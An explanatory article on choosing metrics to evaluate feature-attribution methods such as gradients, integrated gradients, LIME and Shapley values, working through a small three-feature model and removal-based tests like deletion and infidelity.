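# Choosing evaluation metrics for feature-attribution explanations

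## What a feature attribution is and why its quality is hard to measure

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much that input mattered to one particular output. The model is a function fitted to data that takes a description of a case and returns a number, or one number for each possible answer. This output is the model's prediction for that case. Each entry in the description is a feature, such as income or age in a loan application, a word in a sentence, or a pixel or patch in an image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates attribution with a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The attribution gives positive numbers to "sneeze" and "headache" and a negative number to "no fatigue". An attribution method is a procedure that produces such lists.

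The same paper shows why an attribution is useful. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% of held-out posts right. For one post, the attribution put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned to rely on an accidental pattern in the message headers, which its accuracy did not reveal. If the attribution had put weight on "Posting" by mistake, however, people would have thrown away a sound model. The word counts supported the attribution in this case, but such a convenient check is usually unavailable.

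### How the main methods arrive at their numbers

In a linear model that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, the size of each weight shows how important that pixel is. The gradient method extends this idea to deep networks by using a linear function to approximate the network close to any given image. The weights of this function are the gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the absolute value of each weight (for colour images, the largest of the three values at each pixel) and drew the result as a "saliency map". Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

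A gradient measures how quickly the output changes with a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributes to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire output. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value to roughly estimate the feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, but it still gives zero where the output is constant.

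Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat stretch by walking across it. The user picks a starting input x′ (papers call it the baseline; for images it is often a black picture), moves in a straight line from there to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way. Write z(t) for the point a fraction t of the way along, so that z(0) = x′ and z(1) = x, and Fᵢ for the slope of the output F with respect to feature i. The feature then receives its average slope along the line, multiplied by the distance it has moved:

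$$\text{IG}_i = \left[\int_0^1 F_i\big(z(t)\big)\,dt\right] \cdot (x_i - x'_i)$$

The resulting numbers sum exactly to F(x) − F(x′), and 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough in practice. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2016) also uses gradients but stops at the last convolutional layer of an image network. It weights that layer's feature maps by their average gradient and sums them, which highlights a coarse region instead of giving each pixel its own value.

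Other methods run the model on altered inputs and record its outputs, without using its internals. Occlusion, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one part of an image at a time and measures how far the score falls. *RISE* (Petsiuk and colleagues, 2018) hides random subsets of the image and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the versions in which that pixel was visible. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, removes random words or patches, gives more weight to samples that resemble the original, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. Its coefficients are the attribution, and the user limits how many can be nonzero.

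*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. If features are added one at a time, each gets credit for the change in the model's output when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Computing it exactly for d features generally requires the model's output on all 2^d subsets, so most software estimates it by sampling or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

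Many of these methods share a structure. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP, can each be described by three decisions: how to remove features, which model behaviour to analyse, and how to summarise the results as one number per feature. Removing a feature means replacing it with something else, such as zero, an average or a blur, and that replacement is the removal rule. The third decision alone can change the resulting scores, even for a very small model.

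### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a model with three features, a, b and c, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

f = max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c

Features a and b partly stand in for each other, since only the larger of their two terms counts, while c adds its 0.4 regardless. The prediction to explain is the one at a = b = c = 1, where f = 1.0. There are only eight possible inputs, so the model has no secrets:

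| Features present | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full input. Removing a lowers the output by 0.3, from 1.0 to 0.7. Removing b leaves it at 1.0, because a's term is the larger one. Removing c lowers it by 0.4, from 1.0 to 0.6. These decreases are the leave-one-out attribution, (0.3, 0, 0.4).

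The add-one attribution is the rise in output when each feature is added alone to the empty input. The empty input gives 0, and the outputs with one feature added are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, so the attribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.4).

The Shapley value of c is 0.4, because c adds 0.4 in every order. If a precedes b, a adds 0.6 and b adds nothing. If b precedes a, each adds 0.3. Each of these cases occurs in half of the orders, so a averages 0.45 and b averages 0.15, and the full attribution is (0.45, 0.15, 0.4).

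| Attribution | a | b | c | Sum | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | c |
| Add-one | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | a |
| Shapley | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1.0 | a |

Leave-one-out ranks c first, while the other two methods rank a first. Depending on the method, b is either irrelevant or accounts for nearly a third of the output. All three calculations are correct. The first row shows what would happen if a single feature were missing, and the second shows what a feature could produce alone.

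Only the Shapley row adds up to the output being explained. Partly for that reason, Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value gives a more complete account than the other options they compare. They also point out that when a group of features carries the same information, removing them one at a time can give each a score close to zero even though the group matters. If b's coefficient were 0.6 here, leave-one-out would give both a and b exactly zero, although removing both would lower the model's output by 0.6.

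Covert and colleagues also prove that the attributions in all three rows are solutions to the same fitting problem, the one LIME poses, which makes it hard to dismiss any of them. The problem is to fit a constant plus one coefficient per feature to the model's outputs, and the three solutions differ in how they weight the inputs. Leave-one-out counts only inputs with at most one feature missing, add-one counts only those with at most one feature present, and Shapley uses a particular weighting over all the subsets. In the example, the leave-one-out fit has a constant of 0.3, so it is exact on the full input but predicts 0.3 instead of 0 on the empty one. The add-one fit is exact on the empty input but wrongly predicts 1.3 for the full one. No choice of coefficients gets all eight outputs right, because the model takes a maximum and the fit is a sum, so the methods differ in which outputs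 they get wrong.

Other methods produce different scores. If the features can take values between 0 and 1, integrated gradients from the empty input gives (0.6, 0, 0.4), because 0.6a stays above 0.3b all along the straight line from that input. RISE, with each feature visible half of the time, gives (0.8, 0.65, 0.775). It would also give 0.575 to a fourth feature that the model ignored, because it averages the outputs with a feature visible and doesn't subtract the output without it. RISE scores are useful for comparing features, but misleading as measures of how much each feature contributes to the output.

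### Why there is normally no correct answer to compare with

A classifier's predictions can be checked against labels, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions have no such ground truth. The example suggests that the opacity of large models is only part of the reason, because the table lists every output of f and the ranking is still unsettled.

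Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product of two features, x₁x₂, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly when it starts from (0, 0), but gives all of it to x₂ when it starts from (1, 0), because only x₂ changes along the way, even though the model, prediction and method are the same. Sundararajan and colleagues report a similar case for min(x₁, x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients, their own method, assigns the whole change to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. They concede that preferring one result "seems somewhat subjective".

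In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) compared common methods on COMPAS, a real-world tabular dataset, and found that they often named different features as the most important. They attribute this mainly to the methods measuring effects in different ways, rather than to some explanations being better than others. To support this, they trained a network on synthetic data generated from Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. The gradient method gave each linear feature a score close to 1 regardless of the feature's value, while gradient times input gave scores that rose and fell with that value. Both methods describe the network correctly, but the first measures the output's sensitivity to a feature and the second measures the feature's contribution to the output.

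Even with synthetic data, where the experimenter wrote the formula, the experimenter still has to decide which list of numbers counts as the correct attribution. Koenen and Wright cite one group that scored methods against the gradients of the true formula and another that scored them against its Shapley values. They object to using gradients to score any method meant to divide up the output. Planted faults, which are errors someone puts into the data or the model on purpose, come closer to providing a known right answer because they require much less than a full list of correct amounts.

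Real networks add a further difficulty because they are opaque. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of a strange altered input, a flawed model and a flawed attribution method. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their method gave some credit to the leaf underneath. The method may have erred, or the network may really use leaves to recognise butterflies, in which case the odd-looking map is correct.

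To avoid this problem, they chose a method by its axioms, meaning mathematical properties that any reasonable attribution should have, such as giving zero to a feature that the function does not depend on. Others did the same, which Merrick and Taly attribute in *The Explanation Game* (2019) to the difficulty of empirical evaluation. Axioms rule out some methods, such as the plain gradient, which fails one in the flat-stretch example above. But they do not determine a single best method, since integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy a respectable set of axioms and still disagree about min(x₁, x₂).

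### What people mean by a good attribution

Some of the confusion is over terminology. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the formulas researchers use to score explanations and found the same word used for different quantities. It also found single quantities with several names, so what one paper calls robustness is called stability in another and even fidelity in a third. Five qualities are worth distinguishing.

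Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model does, while plausibility is how well it matches what people expect the model to use. For the newsgroup classifier, an attribution that gave weight to "Posting" was faithful but implausible. A metric that rewards plausibility would have rated an unfaithful list of religious words higher, even though that list would have hidden the classifier's fault.

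Robustness is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Subhash and colleagues explain that it appeals to users because they tend to apply an explanation to other cases they see as similar. Simplicity is how little effort the attribution takes to read, which in practice is measured by counting features. A method that returned the same three numbers for every input would be perfectly robust and very simple, but worthless. A faithful attribution may also have to change sharply when the model's behaviour does, which makes it less robust.

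Usefulness is whether people do some task better with the attribution than without it, and the task decides which errors are tolerable. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs every listed feature to be one that really changes the outcome, with a scientist looking for leads in a model of protein interactions, who can weed out false leads but would hate to miss a true one. (They also discuss homogeneity, which is whether the other qualities hold equally across groups of people.)

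Most of the dispute over metrics is about faithfulness, seemingly because it is the only property that has to be checked against how much each feature really mattered to the model, which nobody knows. The other properties can be measured without knowing this. For plausibility, people can mark the relevant words or draw a box around the object. For robustness, a program can search nearby inputs for the largest change in the attribution. Simplicity is a count, and usefulness is expensive to measure but has an outcome that an experimenter can observe.

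### From pictures to numbers

Early papers mostly let readers judge attributions by eye. Simonyan and colleagues printed saliency maps for randomly selected test images, and the maps tended to light up where the object was. Their one numerical test used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without locations. But the test measures how well a map finds the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a perfectly faithful map would highlight the water and score badly.

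A map can also look crisp but reveal little about what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random values. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that filters out negative signals during the backward pass, looked much the same as before. Replacing the weights erased what the network had learned, so maps that barely changed could not have depended much on it.

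In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek and colleagues moved towards scoring attribution maps by experiment. As Sundararajan and colleagues describe the test, the experimenter randomly varies the intensities of the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the model's score drops. A large drop counts in the attribution method's favour. Sundararajan and colleagues were not persuaded, because the altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the score could fall for that reason alone.

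Researchers have also tested attributions with people. Ribeiro and colleagues had non-experts use LIME to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world, and *Grad-CAM* reports that its maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Such studies measure usefulness, but they are slow, and people developing a method want scores quickly. This helps explain the popularity of automatic tests such as the deletion curve, which tracks the model's output as features are removed, most important first. *RISE* used both automatic tests of this kind and a comparison with human annotations. Its method beat existing approaches on the automatic tests but was only competitive with them in the comparison with human annotations.

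Metrics have not led researchers to agree on a best attribution method. According to Koenen and Wright, in most benchmarks built on these metrics the best method depends on the model or the dataset, and researchers have found that the faithfulness metrics are inconsistent with one another and seem to measure different things.

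## Deciding what the attribution should be right about

Before scoring an attribution, the evaluator has to decide what it should measure. "How much did this feature matter?" can mean at least five different things, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

- How does the output react to a small change in the feature? The gradient answers this. So does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input.
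- What does the output lose if the feature goes? Occlusion and the leave-one-out attribution measure this directly.
- What does the feature achieve alone? This is the add-one attribution.
- What is the feature's fair share of the total? The Shapley value and integrated gradients both divide up the difference between the output and a starting output, though by different rules.
- Is the feature related to the outcome in the world? Nobody can answer this from the model alone, because the answer lies in the data.

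LIME and RISE are harder to classify because their scores mix what a feature adds to a nearly full input with what it adds to a nearly empty one.

Even when the question is clear, the correct attribution depends on the baseline with which the input is compared. In Koenen and Wright's synthetic data, the feature X₂ averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. Gradient times input implicitly compares with zero, so it gives X₂ an average contribution of about 2. Integrated gradients from the average input gives X₂ an average contribution of about 0, because it measures only how X₂'s value differs from its average.

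### When the method and the metric have different goals

Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that a metric is a fair test of an attribution only if the two have compatible goals. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is its weight, while the feature's contribution relative to zero is its weight times its value. Suppose one feature has weight 5 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 2. The first has the larger gradient (5 against 1) but the smaller contribution (0.5 against 2). A test that sets features to zero will therefore penalise the gradient's ranking, even though the gradient exactly measures the model's sensitivity to each feature.

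Wang and Wang's sharpest example concerns the Pointing Game, a metric that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. They trained a sparse linear model on handwritten digits and used weight times pixel value as the attribution, which is exact for such a model. They then changed the weight of the top-left pixel for all ten digits so that this pixel always had the highest attribution. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%. The score fell because the model had changed, even though the attribution was as faithful as before.

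In this example, the altered pixel raises the scores of all ten digits equally, so it strongly affects the raw score for "7" but has no effect on the choice of "7" over "1". Anyone choosing a metric therefore has to decide which output the attribution should explain, as well as which question it should answer.

### A feature that the model needs but that carries no information

The question about the world can have a different answer from all the others, even in a model with two features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome to predict is a signal z that is either 1 or −1. The first feature, x₁ = z + η, is the signal plus a disturbance, and the second, x₂ = η, is the disturbance alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly.

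A classifier that uses only x₂ can do no better than guess, because the disturbance is independent of the signal. But without x₂, the model would be less accurate. If the disturbance is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best classifier using only x₁ gets about 84% of cases right, while x₁ − x₂ gets all of them right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning one that has no association with the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

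*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its physiological marker differs between them. A good model will use the patient's sex to subtract the right baseline. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

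We can work through the five questions for one case, z = 1 and η = −1, which gives x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 and an output of 1. We set an absent feature to 0, its average, except in the row where we compute the Shapley value by using the data to estimate absent features.

| What the score measures | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a small change (gradient) | 1 | −1 |
| Loss when removed (leave-one-out) | 0 | 1 |
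| Achieved alone (add-one) | 0 | 1 |
| Fair share (Shapley, absent feature set to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Fair share (Shapley, absent feature estimated from the present one) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Association over the whole dataset (Pattern) | 1 | 0 |

Three of the rows give all the credit to x₂, which has nothing to do with the outcome, and the arithmetic in each is correct. Here x₁ happens to equal its average, so replacing it with the average changes nothing. Only the last row, Pattern, gives x₂ zero. Pattern is a method for linear models that scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output across the data. It produces one set of scores for the whole model, so it cannot explain the model's output for this particular case.

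Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version with correlated noise. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP assigned nonzero importance to the suppressor. Pattern and three other approaches that use the statistics of the data assigned it exactly zero. Looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

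### True to the model or true to the data

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, conclude that correctness has to be defined against the data as well as the model. People use attributions, for example, to check whether a model is sound, look for scientific leads or decide what to change to get a better outcome. They argue that all of these uses assume a highlighted feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property, and most popular methods lack it.

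They think the usual faithfulness metrics fail in the same way. Removing x₂ makes the classifier worse, so any method that gives x₂ a high score passes a removal test. A good result therefore can't show that a feature is informative about the outcome.

This matters for audits because a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute may be exploiting it, or subtracting its influence from other features so that the output no longer varies with it. The attribution can look the same in both cases. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that a model that uses an image watermark only to cancel noise doesn't need correcting, and that a "correction" might reduce its accuracy for no benefit.

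Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued earlier, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, that neither standard is right in general. They compared two versions of the Shapley value that treat absent features differently. The interventional version fills in the absent features without regard to the present ones, which breaks any correlation between the two groups. The observational version averages the model's output over the values the absent features are likely to take, given the present ones.

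Interventional and observational Shapley values can differ for a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, because it was not an input to the model. Observational values did give it credit, because it is correlated with features that the model uses. That credit is a mistake if the attribution is meant to describe what the model computes, but it could help someone who suspects that a model is using correlated features as a substitute for a forbidden one.

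For an applicant refused a loan, Chen and colleagues want an attribution that is true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with rankings from the interventional version. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the change that comes from setting that feature to its average. The test therefore couldn't have favoured the other version, though it does illustrate what the interventional version is for.

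Their biological example has a more independent ground truth. They took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. When they explained a sparse linear model trained on these data, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and a biologist looking for candidates to test wants to know about the others too. The result also depended on the model. Training with a different penalty made the model itself spread weight over correlated genes, which let interventional values recover more of the 40.

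"True to the data" in this sense still falls short of what Haufe and colleagues ask for, since observational Shapley values gave x₂ half the credit in the table above. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace the problem to causal structure, using the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 130 suggests diabetes after an intake of 20, when a healthy patient would average 93, but is normal after an intake of 110, when a healthy patient would average 129. Observational Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for interpreting the test, but it would be absurd to conclude that a large breakfast protects people from the disease.

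Martin and Haufe address this by computing the Shapley value as if someone had set the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Carbohydrates then get no credit. This method requires users to know the causal diagram, which they generally can't infer from observations alone.

The association standard has its own weakness, which is that it misses features that are informative only in combination. Martin and Haufe partly concede this. If two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is whether they match, neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property would have to give both coins zero attribution. This is a problem for Haufe and colleagues, who say the property is needed for purposes that include discovering unknown genetic interactions.

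Part of the dispute is over what it means for a model to use a feature. If a model computes x₁ − x₂, editing only the recorded value of x₂ changes the output. A change in the disturbance that affects both features moves them by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged. Most attribution methods and removal tests make the first kind of change, but the second is closer to what happens in the world.

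Faithfulness is about the model, so crediting x₂ is correct under a faithfulness metric. An engineer would want to know that predictions will fail if the sensor behind x₂ breaks. The credit misleads a reader who takes it as evidence about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of the features a model uses, for example to prune the rest. They object to giving the same list to a physician who asks whether those features have any biological relevance. The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since Chen and colleagues also think that being true to the model is best for most applications.

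### Axioms instead of measurements

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by axioms because they doubted that experiments could show which method was right. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Another, dummy, requires a feature that never affects the output to get a score of zero. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, and linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions.

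Only methods that add up gradients along a path from the starting input to the real one always satisfy all four. If interchangeable features with equal values must also get equal credit, the only single path that qualifies is the straight line, which integrated gradients uses. The Shapley value also qualifies if averaging over several paths is allowed.

This approach is attractive because an axiom is a theorem about the method. Sarpong and Commey point out that, unlike a benchmark result, it holds for every dataset and architecture. When two attributions conflict, they consider it usually ill-posed to ask which is correct, because the real question is which axioms one prefers.

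In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) reply that useless attributions can also satisfy axioms. Giving every pixel the same score is continuous and implementation invariant, and the scores can add up to the output, but they don't show which pixels matter. However, uniform scores violate Dummy if the model ignores even one pixel, so the example counts more against short lists of axioms than against the whole approach.

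A more serious problem is that the axioms can't settle what the attribution should be right about, because the user has to decide that before choosing them. Under the Dummy axiom, body mass index can get no credit in the mortality model, so adopting the axiom means choosing to be true to the model. Chen and colleagues reject it for biological discovery for that reason.

### Matching the test to the question

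The table pairs each question with a family of tests that can address it. Tests with planted faults fit more than one row. If someone stamps a watermark on every training image of one class, the watermark is associated with the outcome in the data, and the model may learn to use it. If it does, people who want attributions to reflect the data and people who want them to reflect the model would both want the watermark highlighted.

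| What the attribution should be right about | Methods built for it | Suitable family of test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a small change | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Change the input slightly and compare the output with what the attribution predicts |
| Loss when the feature goes | Leave-one-out, occlusion | Remove features from the full input |
| What the feature achieves alone | Add-one | Add features to an empty input |
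| Fair share of the total | Shapley value, integrated gradients | Compute the exact shares by the same rule on a small model, and check that the scores add up |
| Relation to the outcome in the world | Pattern; cc-Shapley if the causal diagram is known | Use synthetic data in which the experimenter decides which features carry information |

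## Tests that remove features

If an attribution correctly identifies the features a prediction depends on, removing them should change the prediction. Removal tests turn this expectation into a score. They need only the model, the input and the attribution, so nobody has to mark the relevant features by hand. Unlike the Pointing Game, they do not penalise an attribution for highlighting background that the model uses.

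### From a ranking to a score

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions, highest first.
2. Remove the top feature by putting something else in its place, such as zero (the removal rule).
3. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Without restoring anything, remove the next feature, and continue until none is left.
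5. Reduce the recorded outputs to one number.

Write f₀ for the output on the full input and fₖ for the output once the first k of N features are gone. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these outputs, and a low area is good:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{f_0}{2} + f_1 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \frac{f_N}{2}\right)$$

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages the drops instead, so a high value is good:

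$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(f_0 - f_k\right)$$

For a given model and input, the two formulas always rank attributions the same way, because they add up the same outputs and every order of removal starts at the same f₀ and ends at the same f_N.

The idea has several names. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces it through Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion experiments and a 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues, whose version is called pixel flipping. Samek and colleagues then formalised it as AOPC, and *RISE* introduced the deletion score in 2018. *RISE* removes pixels in batches, which saves computation. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, removing one pixel at a time takes 50,176 runs of the model, while removing 224 at a time takes only 224 runs.

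DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness for text in 2020. In its simplest form, it is the drop in the model's confidence after removing the few words the explanation ranks highest. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) averages that drop over every possible number of removed words, which makes comprehensiveness the same as AOPC with the most important words removed first.

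For the three-feature model, f = max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c, leave-one-out ranks the features c, a, b. Removing them in that order gives outputs of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and a deletion area of 0.467. The Shapley and add-one attributions both rank them a, c, b, which gives outputs of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and an area of 0.500. A lower area is better, so leave-one-out scores better than the other two, and its order is the best of the six possible ones. Their areas range from 0.467 to 0.700, and a random order averages 0.567.

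The difference between 0.467 and 0.500 comes entirely from the first removal. Removing c lowers the output by 0.4, while removing a lowers it by only 0.3 because b's term then takes over. Shapley correctly ranks a first by average contribution over all orders. But when a test starts from the full input, its first step measures the same thing as leave-one-out, the drop from removing one feature.

Edin and colleagues describe decision-flip metrics, which count how many features must be removed before the predicted class changes. These metrics suit some evaluators because they care more about the model's decision than its confidence. A stricter version compares that count with the size of the smallest set of features whose removal changes the prediction. Finding that set with certainty can require trying every subset, which is practical only for small inputs.

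Suppose a lender uses the three-feature model and approves any application scoring at least 0.65. Removing c alone turns approval into refusal, so the leave-one-out order, which removes c first, needs one removal, while the Shapley order needs two. If the lender approves at 0.5 instead, no single removal is enough and both orders need two. The comparison between the attributions can therefore depend on the lender's threshold, even though the model's outputs are the same.

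### Tests that use the size of the scores

The tests so far use an attribution only to rank features, so they ignore how much its values differ. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two attributions for the same input, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). The second assigns the third feature far more importance than the other two combined, but both rank the features in the same order, so they get identical deletion scores.

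The simplest remedy is to correlate the scores with the drops from removing each feature alone. In the three-feature model, those drops are 0.3, 0 and 0.4. The correlation is 1.00 for leave-one-out, 0.92 for Shapley and 0.58 for add-one.

A more general version, the faithfulness correlation of Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), uses random groups of features. The evaluator draws groups S of a fixed size, removes each group, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the group's scores φᵢ:

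$$\text{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S)\right)$$

Correlation has a blind spot, because it stays the same if every group's sum is too high by the same amount. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures the actual size of the errors. Sarpong and Commey give the formula, in which I is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input:

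$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top\phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

The term Iᵀφ is the drop that the attribution predicts, and the rest of the bracket is the actual drop. A lower score is better. If I consists of small random noise, the metric tests how well the attribution describes how the model's output responds to small changes. If I sets a few features to zero, the metric becomes a removal test.

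In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) add attribution magnitudes to the deletion curve. They require the output to fall in proportion to the attribution removed. If the first pixel holds 45% of the total attribution, removing it should reduce the output by 45%. They rescale the output curve to run from 1 to 0 and plot a second curve of the share of attribution still present in the input. The magnitude-aligned deletion score is the area under the output curve plus the area between the two curves, so a mismatch between them makes the score worse.

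All of these tests can be worked out for the three correct attributions of the small model:

| Metric | Better when | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Add-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | lower | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correlation, one feature removed | higher | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Correlation, two features removed | higher | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Infidelity, one feature removed | lower | 0 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
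| Infidelity, two features removed | lower | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Magnitude-aligned deletion | lower | 0.624 | 0.600 | 0.577 |

Each attribution scores best on at least one metric. With two features removed, add-one overestimates every drop by exactly 0.3, so it has a perfect correlation but the worst infidelity. Leave-one-out has the best deletion area but the worst magnitude-aligned score, because it assigns b zero even though b still produces an output of 0.3 just before the last removal.

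Magnitude-aligned scoring solves the problem it was designed for. When Walker and colleagues added a constant to every pixel's attribution, deletion scores did not change, but magnitude-aligned scores got worse. It is less clear whether the method picks better attributions. On a photograph of a warplane, they compared a variant of integrated gradients with guided backpropagation, using the version of the test that adds pixels. The integrated gradients variant scored higher without the penalty for mismatch (0.992 to 0.975), but guided backpropagation scored higher with it (0.908 to 0.809). They consider the second ranking correct because the guided backpropagation map contains less noise.

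Walker and colleagues report that their score ranks attributions more consistently from image to image than deletion does. That consistency is not very reassuring, because in the ImageNet comparison with a convolutional network, the score consistently put guided backpropagation first. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, so a metric that ranks it first may be rewarding maps for looking tidy.

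Li and colleagues evaluate attributions on two measures, soundness and completeness. Soundness is the share of the total attribution that falls on features the model uses to predict. Completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom, is the share of the model's predictive information that the highlighted features cover. An attribution that highlights only one useful pixel is perfectly sound but far from complete. Highlighting everything makes it complete, but also unsound because it includes features the model doesn't use.

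The soundness and completeness metrics use the model's accuracy over a dataset to estimate which features carry predictive information, because this can't be observed directly. The soundness metric adds features in batches, highest attribution first, and treats a batch's attribution as wasted if adding the batch hardly raises accuracy. The completeness metric removes every feature whose score exceeds a cut-off and measures the fall in accuracy. Using a cut-off on the score instead of a fixed number of features makes the result depend on the size of the attributions as well as their order. In one test, two alterations to Grad-CAM maps changed the values a lot and the order very little. The two altered versions had overlapping deletion curves but different soundness and completeness results.

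Li and colleagues acknowledge that their soundness procedure is approximate, because a feature may contribute more alongside some features than others. In the three-feature model, for example, b produces 0.3 alone but adds nothing once a is present. If the procedure reached b after a, it would count any credit for b as wasted.

### When the test computes the attribution

Leave-one-out has a perfect correlation in the table by definition, because the test measures how far the output falls when each feature is removed, and those three drops are the leave-one-out attribution. The 1.00 for add-one also follows by definition, because removing two of the three features leaves one, and add-one measures the effect of each feature alone.

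The same thing happens with infidelity for any choice of removals. Sarpong and Commey report a result by Yeh and colleagues that gives the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity:

$$\phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[II^\top\right]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[I\,\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\right]$$

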